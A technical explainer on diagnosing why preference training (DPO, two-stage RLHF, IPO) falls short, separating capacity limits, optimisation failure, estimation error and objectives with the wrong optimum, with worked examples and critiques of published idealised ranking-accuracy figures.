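# Diagnostic experiments for telling capacity limits from optimisation failure in preference training

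## How preference training works and the ways it can fall short

Preference training comes late in the making of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions from example answers. Developers train it on comparisons, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a person or another model liked better. The aim is for the model to write more responses of the preferred kind. The trained model can fall short by still giving the worse response in a training pair the higher probability, or by doing well on the pairs but writing answers that judges like no better than before.

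Different faults can produce the same symptom. There may be no setting of the model's weights that would do better, or the training run may have missed one that exists. The preference pairs may be too few or too noisy, or the training objective's optimum may differ from the wanted behaviour. Diagnostic experiments try to tell these faults apart, so each fault needs a definition that a measurement could contradict.

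### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. A language model gives every response a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the word pieces the model produces one at a time). Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. The product is tiny for any response of ordinary length, so they work with its natural logarithm.

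To turn labels into something trainable, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a hidden score, its reward r, and the probability that an annotator picks response A over response B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap counts: adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing.

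The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a score and that the gap between two scores equals the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. This assumption can be false. If 73% of annotators pick A over B and 73% pick B over C, each gap is about 1, so the model implies a gap of about 2 between A and C, which means 88% pick A over C. If the true figure is also 73%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the majority preferences are consistent with ranking A first, B second and C third. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this misfit by summing the log-odds around each triangle of responses. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

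The older route from pairs to policy has two stages, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe before offering their alternative. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers and keep a frozen copy of it, the reference model. They then build an explicit reward model by adding to a language model an output layer that returns a single score, and they train it on the pairs with the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). That loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. In the second stage the policy writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (commonly proximal policy optimisation, PPO) adjusts the policy to maximise

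average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly the penalty discourages that movement. In this convention, a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy generating texts that the reward model scores accurately, and it guards against collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

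Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduces the two stages to one. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to the objective above, in which the reward for a response equals β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The log-ratios can therefore replace the reward model, and training needs no reinforcement learning. DPO keeps two models in memory, while the two-stage method needs four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

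With p for the probability under the model in training and q for the probability under the reference model, the loss on one pair is

loss = −log σ( β log[p(chosen)/q(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/q(rejected)] ).

The first term inside the brackets is the implicit reward of the chosen response. It is positive if training has made that response more probable than under the reference model. The second term is the implicit reward of the rejected response, and the difference between the two is the reward margin. The logistic function turns the margin into a predicted probability that an annotator would pick the chosen response, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

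For a pair with β = 0.1, the reference model might give the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, perhaps because the chosen response is longer and every extra token lowers the product. At the start of training p equals q, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, the margin is 0 and σ(0) = 1/2. The loss is −log(1/2) = ln 2 = 0.693. Every pair starts at this value, even when the reference model favours the rejected response, so 0.693 is a convenient check that a DPO run began correctly.

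Suppose some training moves the two log-probabilities to −58 and −53. The chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2, which gives an implicit reward of 0.2, and the rejected response's has fallen by 3, which gives an implicit reward of −0.3. The margin is 0.5, the predicted probability is σ(0.5) = 0.62, and the loss has fallen to 0.474.

### Three measures of success

The loss on that pair has fallen, but the model still gives the rejected response e^5, or about 150, times the probability of the preferred one. Two accuracy measures give different results here.

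Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. For an explicit reward model, this means comparing two scores. For a DPO model, the reward is implicit, so reward accuracy measures how often training has shifted probability toward the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the reference model. Wills and colleagues define reward accuracy over the whole population of comparisons and give half credit for ties.

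Ranking accuracy does not use the reference model. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define it as the share of pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the rejected one. They consider it more important in practice than accuracy based on the policy's ratio to the reference model, because users receive samples from the policy itself. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their raw probability. Dividing the log-probability by length corrects the comparison in theory, but it is unclear how to sample from the length-normalised distribution.

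The table shows the example pair in three states. The last state comes from a different continuation of training, in which both responses have lost probability.

| State | Log-prob., chosen | Log-prob., rejected | Reward margin | Loss | Reward accuracy | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −60 | −50 | 0 | 0.693 | tie | 0 |
| State A | −58 | −53 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 1 | 0 |
| State B | −62 | −67 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 1 | 1 |

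For this pair, the ranking flips once the margin exceeds β × 10 = 1, which corresponds to a loss below 0.313. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly stays correct at any loss below 0.693. So the same average loss can go with quite different ranking accuracies, depending on the reference model.

In state B all three numbers look good, but the model is only about one-seventh as likely to write the chosen response as it was before training. The missing probability has moved to responses outside the pair. The loss has no term for the quality of those responses, so they could be excellent or gibberish.

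Win rate addresses this. The trained model and a baseline model each generate responses to the same prompts, and a judge picks the better response in each pair; the win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in the sampling distribution. But win rate depends on the judge. Chen and colleagues note that human judges are costly and their verdicts vary with who is in the pool, while language-model judges are cheaper but have biases of their own. A rise in win rate also does not show which fault in training was fixed.

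### Four parts of the shortfall

Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the excess error of a trained predictor into approximation error, estimation error and optimisation error. In preference training, approximation error is a capacity limit. Suppose, as an invented example, that annotators split 75 to 25 on every pair. Because they disagree, even a perfect predictor would have an average loss of 0.56 on new pairs. Suppose also that, on new pairs, the best setting of the model's weights has a loss of 0.58, the setting that exactly minimises loss on the collected pairs has 0.63, and the actual run has 0.66. The excess error of 0.10 then consists of 0.02 approximation error, 0.05 estimation error and 0.03 optimisation error. A developer who measures held-out loss, meaning loss on pairs kept out of training, sees only the 0.66.

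A policy class has a **capacity limit** when no setting of the trainable weights reaches the target. The policy class is the set of policies that those settings can produce, so freezing half the layers of a large model can create a limit. Whether there is a limit also depends on the target, since a class may be able to fit a thousand given pairs but not match the preferences of a population. Finding one setting that reaches the target, by any method, rules out a capacity limit. Even a hundred failed runs can't prove that one exists, because the next run might succeed.

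An **optimisation failure** occurs when some values of the trainable weights would give a lower training loss on the same pairs and objective, but the run did not find them. To show this, an experimenter has to find such values, for instance by training with another learning rate. A high training loss alone does not distinguish an optimisation failure from a capacity limit. The failure need not be a mistake, since Bottou and Bousquet show that stopping short of the minimum can be the right choice when computing time is the scarce resource. Removing the failure lowers training loss by definition, but held-out loss may rise or fall because the model may also fit noise in the collected pairs more closely.

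**Estimation error.** Because the collection of pairs is finite and its labels are noisy, the setting that fits it best differs from the one that would do best on new pairs. The test is to collect more pairs from the same source and retrain with everything else unchanged. Held-out loss should fall, and training loss will usually rise a little because more pairs are harder to fit at once. In the 75-to-25 example, a training loss well under 0.56 would be a sign that the model has begun to memorise individual labels.

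For DPO, Wills and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess loss that is a sum of separate terms for network capacity, finite data, optimisation error and preferences that violate the Bradley-Terry model. The proof covers networks of a simple type with bounded scores, under a smoothness assumption. Because it gives only upper bounds, it cannot show how much each source contributes to the 0.10 excess loss in an actual run. It does support treating the sources as distinct, and in particular separating Bradley-Terry violations from limited capacity. In the triangle of 73% preferences above, a model of any size that works by score differences keeps some excess loss, which someone looking only at the loss could mistake for a capacity limit.

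**The objective's optimum may not be the wanted behaviour.** In that case, even an arbitrarily large model with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser would give the wrong result. Suppose that in State A, 62% of annotators favour the chosen response. The Bradley-Terry gap for a 62% share is 0.5, which is the reward margin the model has already reached. The loss on this pair, averaged over annotators, is therefore at its minimum, and a wider margin would raise it. Yet the model is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected response than the chosen one.

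In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "undesirable solution space" for the set of policies that improve on the reference model's ranking of a pair but still favour the rejected response. They present this as a difference between DPO and the two-stage route. But they also acknowledge that the exact optimum of the two-stage objective favours the rejected response on the same pairs, which suggests that the cause is the tie to the reference model, which both routes share. The objective is the wrong one if the aim is correct ranking, but the KL penalty is there to hold the policy back, and that may be appropriate when a weak majority of annotators disagrees with a strong prior in the reference model.

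Yang and colleagues add that the updates weaken before the ranking flips, so training can get stuck. The weight on a pair's update is σ(−margin), which starts at 0.5 for every pair. In the example it is still 0.27 at the flip, so training is unlikely to get stuck. If the reference model had favoured the rejected response by 50 instead of 10, the flip would come at a margin of 5 and a weight of 0.007, and getting stuck would be a serious concern. That concern is about optimisation, and it adds to the one about the objective.

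The test for this fourth part is to bring the training loss close to its minimum and check whether the wanted behaviour follows. Ranking accuracy or win rate should improve when the objective changes. The loss can't measure this improvement because losses under different objectives, or DPO losses at different values of β, are in different units.

### Why the distinction matters

Each part has its own remedy, and each remedy should leave its own trace in the measurements.

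| Part of the shortfall | Remedy | What should shrink or rise if the remedy works |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity limit | Larger model, or more trainable weights | The lowest reachable training loss falls; held-out loss falls too if there is enough data |
| Optimisation failure | Better training recipe: learning rate, schedule, length of training | Training loss falls with data, objective and model unchanged |
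| Estimation error | More pairs, or cleaner labels | Held-out loss falls, and with it the gap to training loss |
| Wrong optimum | New objective, or another β or reference model | Win rate or ranking accuracy rises; losses are not comparable |

The wrong remedy costs money and can make the model worse. Bottou and Bousquet point out that a larger family of predictors lowers approximation error but raises estimation error, so a developer who is short of data and buys a bigger model may end up with worse held-out loss. If the objective has the wrong optimum, a better optimiser reaches that optimum sooner. In two-stage training, the diagnosis has to cover both the reward model and the policy, because enlarging the policy does not fix a reward model that is too weak. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) distinguish the case where the reward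 model cannot represent the true reward from the case where the policy cannot represent the best policy, and they treat both separately from finite-sample errors.

Remedies also overlap in their effects, which is the main difficulty in inferring the cause of a failure from the remedy that fixes it. A larger model can represent more policies, but it may also be easier to train, so a lower training loss after scaling up does not prove that the smaller model had reached its capacity limit. Proving that would require showing that no other setting of the smaller model's weights gives a lower loss than the one it reached.

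## Calculating the ranking accuracy of a perfectly trained model

A perfectly trained model can still rank a pair in the wrong order, because the penalty for departing from the reference model may outweigh the raters' preference. Using the exact solution of the two-stage objective, we can calculate which pairs are affected from the reference model and the raters' votes, without running any training.

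### The exact optimum

Take a single prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the model in training gives to response y, q(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward. The objective is average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log[ p(y) / q(y) ].

The sums run over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimum by merging the two sums. Because r(y) equals β times the logarithm of e^(r(y)/β), the objective becomes

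J(p) = −β Σ p(y) log[ p(y) / ( q(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) ].

This would be −β times a KL divergence if the expression q(y) e^(r(y)/β) added up to 1 over all responses. It usually doesn't, so call its total Z and divide by it:

p*(y) = q(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

Now p* is a proper probability distribution, and the objective reads

J(p) = β log Z − β × KL divergence of p from p*.

Z depends on the rewards and the reference model but not on p, so J increases only when the divergence shrinks. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p* is the unique optimum. This result is older than DPO. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) credits it to a 2022 paper by Korbak and colleagues.

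Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1, the optimal policy assigns them probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The probability of the best response has more than tripled, but it is still less likely than the response with reward 1. At β = 0.5, its probability is 0.66 and it becomes the most likely response.

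The derivation lets p be any distribution. Rafailov and colleagues state the result for "a general non-parametric policy class", which is broader than the set of distributions that a real network with a fixed number of weights can represent.

### From votes to a ranking

For a language model, Z is a sum over every text the model could write, and nobody can compute it. But Z is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of their ratio:

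p*(chosen) / p*(rejected) = [ q(chosen) / q(rejected) ] × e^((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β).

Let α be the share of raters who prefer the chosen response. Under the Bradley-Terry model the reward gap is the log-odds of α, so e raised to the gap is α/(1−α), and the ratio becomes

p*(chosen) / p*(rejected) = [ q(chosen) / q(rejected) ] × ( α/(1−α) )^(1/β).

Chen and colleagues prove this formula for both training routes. For DPO, the loss on a pair, averaged over raters, is lowest when the predicted probability σ(margin) equals α, and solving that equation for the probability ratio gives the same expression. They point out that the formula also follows from earlier work. Their contribution is to use it as a benchmark, by defining the *idealised ranking accuracy* of a dataset as the share of pairs for which the formula's right-hand side exceeds 1.

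The formula is easier to use in log form, where the perfectly trained model's log-ratio is the reference model's log-ratio plus 1/β times the log-odds of α. The log-ratios are measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits.

In the earlier example pair, the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability 10 nats higher than the chosen one, which makes it about 22,000 times likelier. If 80% of raters prefer the chosen response, the log-odds of preference are ln 4 = 1.39. With β = 0.1, dividing by β gives 13.9 nats, which exceeds the 10-nat gap, so the perfectly trained model is about 48 times likelier to write the chosen response than the rejected one. If 70% prefer it, the same calculation gives only 8.5 nats, and the rejected response remains 4.6 times likelier. The perfectly trained model's average loss on the pair is then 0.61, the lowest possible, so searching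 for a better learning rate to correct this ranking would waste time.

The break-even share for this pair is σ(10β), which is 73% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it is 52.5%, so almost any majority is enough. At β = 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, 99.3% of the raters must prefer the chosen response.

The formula determines the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses in a pair, but not the rest of the distribution. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* with three responses, only two of which are compared in the data. Infinitely many policies minimise the training loss they study, all with the same probability ratio between the two compared responses but with any probability on the third. So one can calculate an idealised ranking accuracy from pairs, but there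 is no corresponding idealised win rate.

### The gap between measured and idealised accuracy

Chen and colleagues applied the formula to four chat models of about seven billion parameters from 2023 and early 2024: Zephyr from Hugging Face, Tulu 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, Gemma from Google and Llama 2 Chat from Meta. They needed several votes per pair, but most preference datasets have one rater or publish only the majority verdict, so they used a validation split of AlpacaFarm, a research framework for learning from human feedback, in which four people judged each pair.

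The formula divides by zero for unanimous pairs, so Chen and colleagues replaced the losing share of 0 with 0.001. They did not know β for every model, so they calculated the idealised accuracy at five values (0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 10) and reported the minimum, median and maximum. The table leaves out tied votes.

| Model | Raw: measured | Raw: idealised median (range over β) | Length-normalised: measured | Length-normalised: idealised median (range over β) |
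|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 40% | 99% (91 to 100%) | 53% | 97% (87 to 100%) |
| Gemma | 40% | 93% (67 to 100%) | 54% | 73% (73 to 97%) |
| Tulu 2 | 42% | 99% (91 to 100%) | 53% | 97% (87 to 100%) |
| Zephyr | 42% | 99% (90 to 100%) | 54% | 98% (86 to 100%) |

The shortfall from the medians ranges from 19 points (Gemma, length-normalised) to 59 (Llama 2 Chat, raw). Chen and colleagues call this the alignment gap. If the numbers are right, the objective's own optimum explains little of the models' total shortfall from perfect accuracy. Zephyr's length-normalised median is 98%, so the objective accounts for 2 points and something else accounts for the other 44.

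### What the gap contains

The proof assumes an "adequately expressive" model, so the formula gives the ranking accuracy of the best possible distribution, which a model with seven billion weights may be unable to produce. A model whose weights have no setting that ranks the pairs correctly and a model whose training stopped too early could both score 54%, so the gap between measured and calculated accuracy isn't enough to distinguish a capacity limit from an optimisation failure. With a restricted policy class, the formula may not even describe the optimum, and *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a three-response case in which DPO reverses the correct order.

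The formula also describes a model trained on the same pairs it is asked to rank. Chen and colleagues do not report that any of the four models trained on AlpacaFarm, and they note that many of the models they tested have undocumented training data. The split they used comes from an evaluation set. If a model never saw these pairs, part of its gap comes from the change in prompts, responses and raters, and more capacity or better optimisation on the original data may not remove that part.

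In their fuller results, preference training barely changed accuracy on these pairs. After DPO, Zephyr went from 54.5% to 54.3% length-normalised and from 41.5% to 42.1% raw. Tulu 2 went from 53.2% to 53.4% length-normalised and from 41.9% to 42.1% raw. The table is equally consistent with two explanations. The training data may have had little to do with AlpacaFarm, or DPO may rarely change rankings on any data. Chen and colleagues conclude the latter, partly from training runs of their own on known data.

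The reference model raises a similar doubt for Llama 2 Chat and Gemma. Two-stage training normally starts from a fine-tuned model, but Chen and colleagues list only the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma among their reference models. If they used those, the idealised values are for a training run that nobody carried out.

Noise in the estimate of α can also inflate the idealised accuracy. For the earlier pair with a 10-nat handicap, β = 0.1 and a true share of 70%, the real optimum gets the ranking wrong. If four raters split three to one for the truly preferred response, the estimated α is 0.75 and the contribution is 11 nats, which is enough to flip the ranking. A unanimous vote for that response also flips it. If most of the four happen to prefer the other response, the labels swap and the reference model's ranking counts as correct. An even split is a tie, which the table leaves out.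 Every outcome that counts therefore scores this pair as one that perfect training gets right. The smallest possible majority among four raters is 75%, so the idealised accuracy is too high whenever true majorities are often slimmer than that.

The constant of 0.001 pushes in the same direction. With it, four agreeing votes imply that 99.9% of people agree, although four raters will all prefer the chosen response 41% of the time when only 80% of people prefer it. At β = 0.1, a unanimous vote becomes 69 nats with this constant, compared with 16 under a common and milder correction that adds one imaginary vote to each side.

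The raw idealised values are hard to believe for another reason. When the label follows the majority, idealised accuracy can only fall as β rises, so the minimum in each row is the value at β = 10. At that setting, a unanimous vote multiplies the reference ratio by 1000^(1/10), about 2, and a three-to-one vote multiplies it by 1.12. If Zephyr's reference is the version before DPO, it ranks 41.5% of the pairs correctly. Reaching 90% would require the reference model to favour the rejected response by less than a factor of 2 in nearly half of all pairs. But the log-probabilities of whole responses commonly differ by many nats, and Chen and colleagues note large reference biases toward the rejected response in another dataset.

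The length-normalised values avoid that difficulty but have another. At the true optimum, the raters' contribution is part of the log-probability, so dividing by length should shrink it too. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a three-to-one vote at β = 0.1 adds 11 nats to the whole log-ratio, or 0.11 per token. Chen and colleagues insert normalised reference probabilities into the formula but keep the full 11 nats. Those columns therefore describe an objective defined on normalised probabilities, which standard DPO does not use. The formula for raw probabilities and the measured accuracies still hold, but the figure of 19 to 59 points does not look like a reliable measure of the gap between a perfectly trained model's accuracy and the measured accuracies.

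α also doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer a response. The calculation counts the majority's choice as correct, but a 70% share could come from 70 people with a slight preference and 30 with a strong one the other way. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when raters are of different types, no method can learn from comparisons how responses rank by average reward without some information about who made the comparisons. A model could therefore reach 100% idealised accuracy and still rank some responses against the average interest of its users.

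Later work has mostly used measured ranking accuracy. *FocalPO* (2025) cites Chen and colleagues when it questions DPO's emphasis on wrongly ranked pairs, and proposes concentrating on pairs the model already ranks correctly. *AMaPO* (2025) uses ranking accuracy as its main measure because win rates are costly and awkward to track during training. It also treats the sign of a transformed margin as equivalent to ranking accuracy for most DPO-style methods. That equivalence fails if the transformation includes DPO's reference terms. For example, the pair in State A has a positive reward margin of 0.5 but is ranked wrongly.

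### Labels from a single rater

Most preference datasets have one label per pair, and taking that label at face value means setting α to 1. Then (α/(1−α))^(1/β) is infinite for every β, and the idealised ranking accuracy is 100% for any reference model. Chen and colleagues warn against this reading because the optimal ratio is infinite when all of humanity agrees on a pair, but one person's judgement gives only a poor estimate of α.

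On a pair with a single label, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. Azar and colleagues showed in 2023 that if raters always prefer one response, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite reward gap, and the optimal policy gives the other response zero probability however large the KL coefficient is. Even when only 80% of raters prefer a response, a small sample of votes can easily be unanimous, and the optimum for that sample is just as extreme. They trace the problem to the log-odds, which have no upper limit. Moving from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds about as much to the reward gap as moving from 50% to 91%.

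One toy experiment used three possible responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and one observed comparison for each pair: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. A three-parameter policy was trained for 18,000 steps, ten times for each setting. DPO converged on writing *a* every time, at every KL coefficient tested. The policy had enough capacity for a problem this small, and the optimiser was working correctly.

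With one label per pair and a flexible enough model, there is always a setting with lower training loss. If an optimisation failure is defined as a run that misses such a setting, every run that stops is a failure. A more limited model may avoid this problem because it can't fit each label separately and has to average over similar pairs, in which case the capacity limit is useful. Early stopping has a comparable effect. Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage training is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite and gives the policy a finite target. Two-stage and single-stage training have the same optimum in theory, but with one label per pair neither is likely to reach it.

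Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds of the preference probability with the probability itself. The probability can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty still constrains the model. The resulting loss pulls the gain in log-ratio over the reference model toward a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ multiplies the KL penalty as β does above. With two responses, a uniform reference model and unanimous raters, the IPO optimum gives the preferred response 62% at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1, while DPO's optimum gives it 100% at both. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) still present IPO as the answer to this kind of overfitting. Their coefficients differ from those used here, since the first paper places 1/β in front of the KL penalty and the second sets the target at 1/β instead of 1/(2τ).

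Because IPO's target is finite, a wrong ranking can be checked against the optimum even when each pair has only one label. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2τ) nats, a model with zero IPO loss will still rank the pair wrongly. At τ = 0.1 the target is 5 nats, so the pair with the 10-nat handicap stays wrong after perfect training. Ranking it correctly would require τ below 0.05.

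## What theory predicts when the model cannot represent the optimum

The formula for idealised ranking accuracy does not account for the limits of the policy class. If every pair has infinitely many votes, the Bradley-Terry model holds, and the optimiser finds the exact minimum of the loss, then there is no estimation or optimisation error, and any remaining excess loss comes from a capacity limit.

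### The nearest reward the policy can express

Each setting of the weights gives every response an implicit reward, so a policy class can express a particular set of implicit rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proves that if the true reward lies outside this set, DPO selects the implicit reward nearest to it. For each pair of responses, the true and implicit rewards each imply a probability that a rater prefers the first response. The distance is the sum of the KL divergences between these two probabilities, each multiplied by the number of times raters compared the pair.

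The proof splits the average loss on each pair into the entropy of the votes, which comes from disagreement among raters, and this KL divergence. The entropy doesn't depend on the model's weights, so minimising the loss means minimising the weighted misfit. If some setting of the weights reproduces every preference probability, every misfit is zero there and the counts don't affect the solution. If no setting does, a better fit on one pair means a worse fit on another, and the counts determine the compromise.

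### Three responses and one weight

The same paper has an example small enough to solve by hand. A prompt has three possible responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best and response 3 the worst. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single weight t and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^−t and 1, respectively.

Response 3 always ranks between the other two, so no value of t produces the correct order. A negative t ranks two of the three pairs correctly, and a positive t ranks only one correctly. Idealised ranking accuracy would be 100% here, because the reference model is neutral and a majority favours the better response in every pair, but no policy in the class can exceed 67%.

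The table shows the reward gap in each pair and the gap the policy can express. The normalising constant cancels within a pair, so these expressions are exact.

| Pair | True reward gap | Implicit reward gap | βt that fits this pair exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minus 2 | −1 | 2βt | −0.5 |
| 1 minus 3 | +1 | βt | +1 |
| 2 minus 3 | +2 | −βt | −2 |

The policy can fit any one pair perfectly, but no value of t fits even two of them. With n12, n13 and n23 for the numbers of comparisons, the loss is at its minimum when

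2 n12 [σ(2βt) − σ(−1)] + n13 [σ(βt) − σ(1)] + n23 [σ(βt) − σ(−2)] = 0.

If comparisons of responses 1 and 3 far outnumber the others, only the middle term matters and βt goes to +1. At β = 1, the three probabilities become 67%, 9% and 24%. The best response loses nearly three quarters of its probability, and the average reward drops from 2 to 1.85. With equal counts, the equation reduces to σ(2βt) + σ(βt) = 0.694, which gives βt ≈ −0.43. The probabilities are then 21%, 48% and 31%, and the average reward rises to 2.17. βt changes sign when raters compare responses 1 and 3 about 3.6 times as often as each of the other pairs. In the paper's own unbalanced run, with counts of 5, 5 and 50, DPO ended at t = 0.40 and an average reward of 1.90.

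Two-stage training with the true reward can't lower the average reward in this way. The reference model is in the policy class and has zero KL penalty, so a policy with a lower average reward would score worse than the reference model on the two-stage objective. DPO's loss doesn't guarantee that the average reward won't fall.

In the equal-counts case, the loss starts at 0.693 and falls to 0.651 at the best value of t. A policy that could represent any distribution would reach 0.510, which is the loss due to disagreement among raters. The remaining 0.141 is approximation error caused by the capacity limit, and neither a longer run nor more votes would reduce it. On the pair of responses 1 and 3, the loss rises from 0.693 to 0.81, because fitting that pair better would raise the loss on the other pairs by more. Someone who tracked only that pair might well suspect an optimisation failure.

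### Reweighting the pairs

Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on this work, warned that such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data. As a diagnostic, this suggests training one model on the original pairs and another with some of the pairs repeated to give them more weight, then comparing the two models' preference probabilities on a fixed set of pairs. Under the ideal conditions above, the probabilities are the same for both models if the policy has enough capacity, but they generally differ if it is at its capacity limit.

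Outside those conditions, the solution can move for other reasons. The earlier triangle of 73% preferences violates the Bradley-Terry model. Its best-fitting gap between A and C is about 1.37 with equal weights and, in a model of any size, shrinks toward 1 as the weight on comparisons of A and C increases. With one label per pair, the loss may have no minimum, and extra weight on a pair mainly changes how early in the run the model fits it. The test therefore needs pairs with several labels each, a check that the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, and runs that continue until the loss has settled. It also needs repeat runs with the original weights to show how much the result varies by chance.

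### When the reward model or the policy is too weak

Shi and colleagues analyse what happens when the reward model, the policy or both lack capacity, again with infinite data and exact optimisation. They score a policy by the two-stage objective, using the true reward. They also consider online DPO, in which the policy generates new pairs during training and raters label them.

| Reward model can represent the true reward | Policy can represent the optimal policy | Two-stage training | DPO | Online DPO |
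|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Optimal | Optimal | Optimal |
| Yes | No | Best policy in the class | No better, sometimes worse | No better than two-stage; may not improve on DPO |
| No | Yes | No better than DPO, sometimes worse | Optimal | Optimal |
| No | No | Depends on the learned reward | Depends on the implicit reward | Can beat both others |

The online entry in the third row follows from the result about nearest rewards. If the model can represent the optimal policy, that policy fits every pair exactly, so choosing different pairs doesn't change the optimum as long as they still cover the responses.

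For the second row, Shi and colleagues construct a case with two good responses of reward 12 and a bad one of reward 0. The policy's log-probability for the bad response is always halfway between those for the good ones, which can't differ by more than 4. At β = 1, two-stage training favours one good response as far as this limit allows, which cuts the probability of the bad response from 33% to 12%. DPO doesn't change the policy, because raters are evenly split between the two good responses and the effects of the two comparisons with the bad one cancel out. Online DPO doesn't change it either, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss close to the two-stage objective.

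This case also shows that a single reweighting can miss the solution's dependence on the weights. Increasing the weight on both comparisons with the bad response leaves the solution at zero because their effects still cancel, but increasing the weight on only one of them moves it. Experimenters should therefore try several reweightings before concluding that the solution is stable.

In the fourth row, two-stage training and DPO give identical results if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy. Online DPO can do better, as Shi and colleagues show by changing the rewards in their example to 24, 12 and 0. DPO on pairs drawn from the reference model then gives the best response a probability of about 59%, while online DPO reaches 87%. Online sampling reweights the data, because pairs containing the best response become more common as the policy produces it more often.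 An improvement from on-policy data therefore doesn't rule out a capacity limit.

If the two sets of rewards differ in size, either route can give the better result. In one of the constructions, a reward model with a wider range than the policy makes the result worse. It learns a reward that ranks the responses better but is too large in scale, so the policy moves too far from the reference model.

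Two-stage training can beat DPO because the policy is weak, as in the second row of the table, but finite data can produce the same ordering when both models have all the capacity they need. The ordering alone is therefore not enough to infer a weak policy.

### Why the policy has the harder target

An explicit reward model scores a finished response, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so its first choice has to reflect everything that may follow. In the optimal policy, the probability of the next token is proportional to its reference probability times e^(q/β), where q is the token's value. For the last token of a response, q is the reward. For an earlier token, q is β times the logarithm of the average of e^(q′/β) over the tokens that could come next, where q′ is the value of each of those tokens and the average is weighted by their probabilities under the reference model.

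In an invented example, β = 1 and a response can begin with one of two tokens. After the first token, 10% of the reference model's endings have reward 2 and the rest have reward 0. After the second, every ending has reward 1. The first token's value is log(0.9 + 0.1 × e²) = 0.49 and the second's is 1, so the optimal policy shifts probability toward the second token, even though the best complete response begins with the first. If half the endings after the first token had reward 2, its value would be 1.43 and the optimal policy would shift probability toward it instead. The rewards are the same in both versions, so the same reward model would fit both, but the optimal policies differ.

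Shi and colleagues call this the "curse of value function". They argue that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to fall short of its target, and that this is why developers can get by with small reward models. Their example is a 2022 system that paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. The argument is about the relative difficulty of the two targets, so it doesn't show that any particular policy is too small.

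The policy in two-stage training has to learn the same token values as DPO, but it can learn them by generating responses that the reward model scores, which takes computing time but no new labels. DPO has to learn them from the preference pairs.

### Estimation error that looks like a capacity limit

Having to learn more from the preference pairs increases the estimation error, which Shi and colleagues quantify in a task with two-token responses. Each token has d numerical features. The part of the reward to be learned depends on only k of the first token's features, with k much smaller than d. The policy's target for that token also includes the value of what comes next, which can involve nearly all d features. With n preference pairs, the squared error in the reward gaps is of order d/n for DPO and (k log d)/n for a reward model. Both models can represent their targets, so none of the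 difference is due to capacity.

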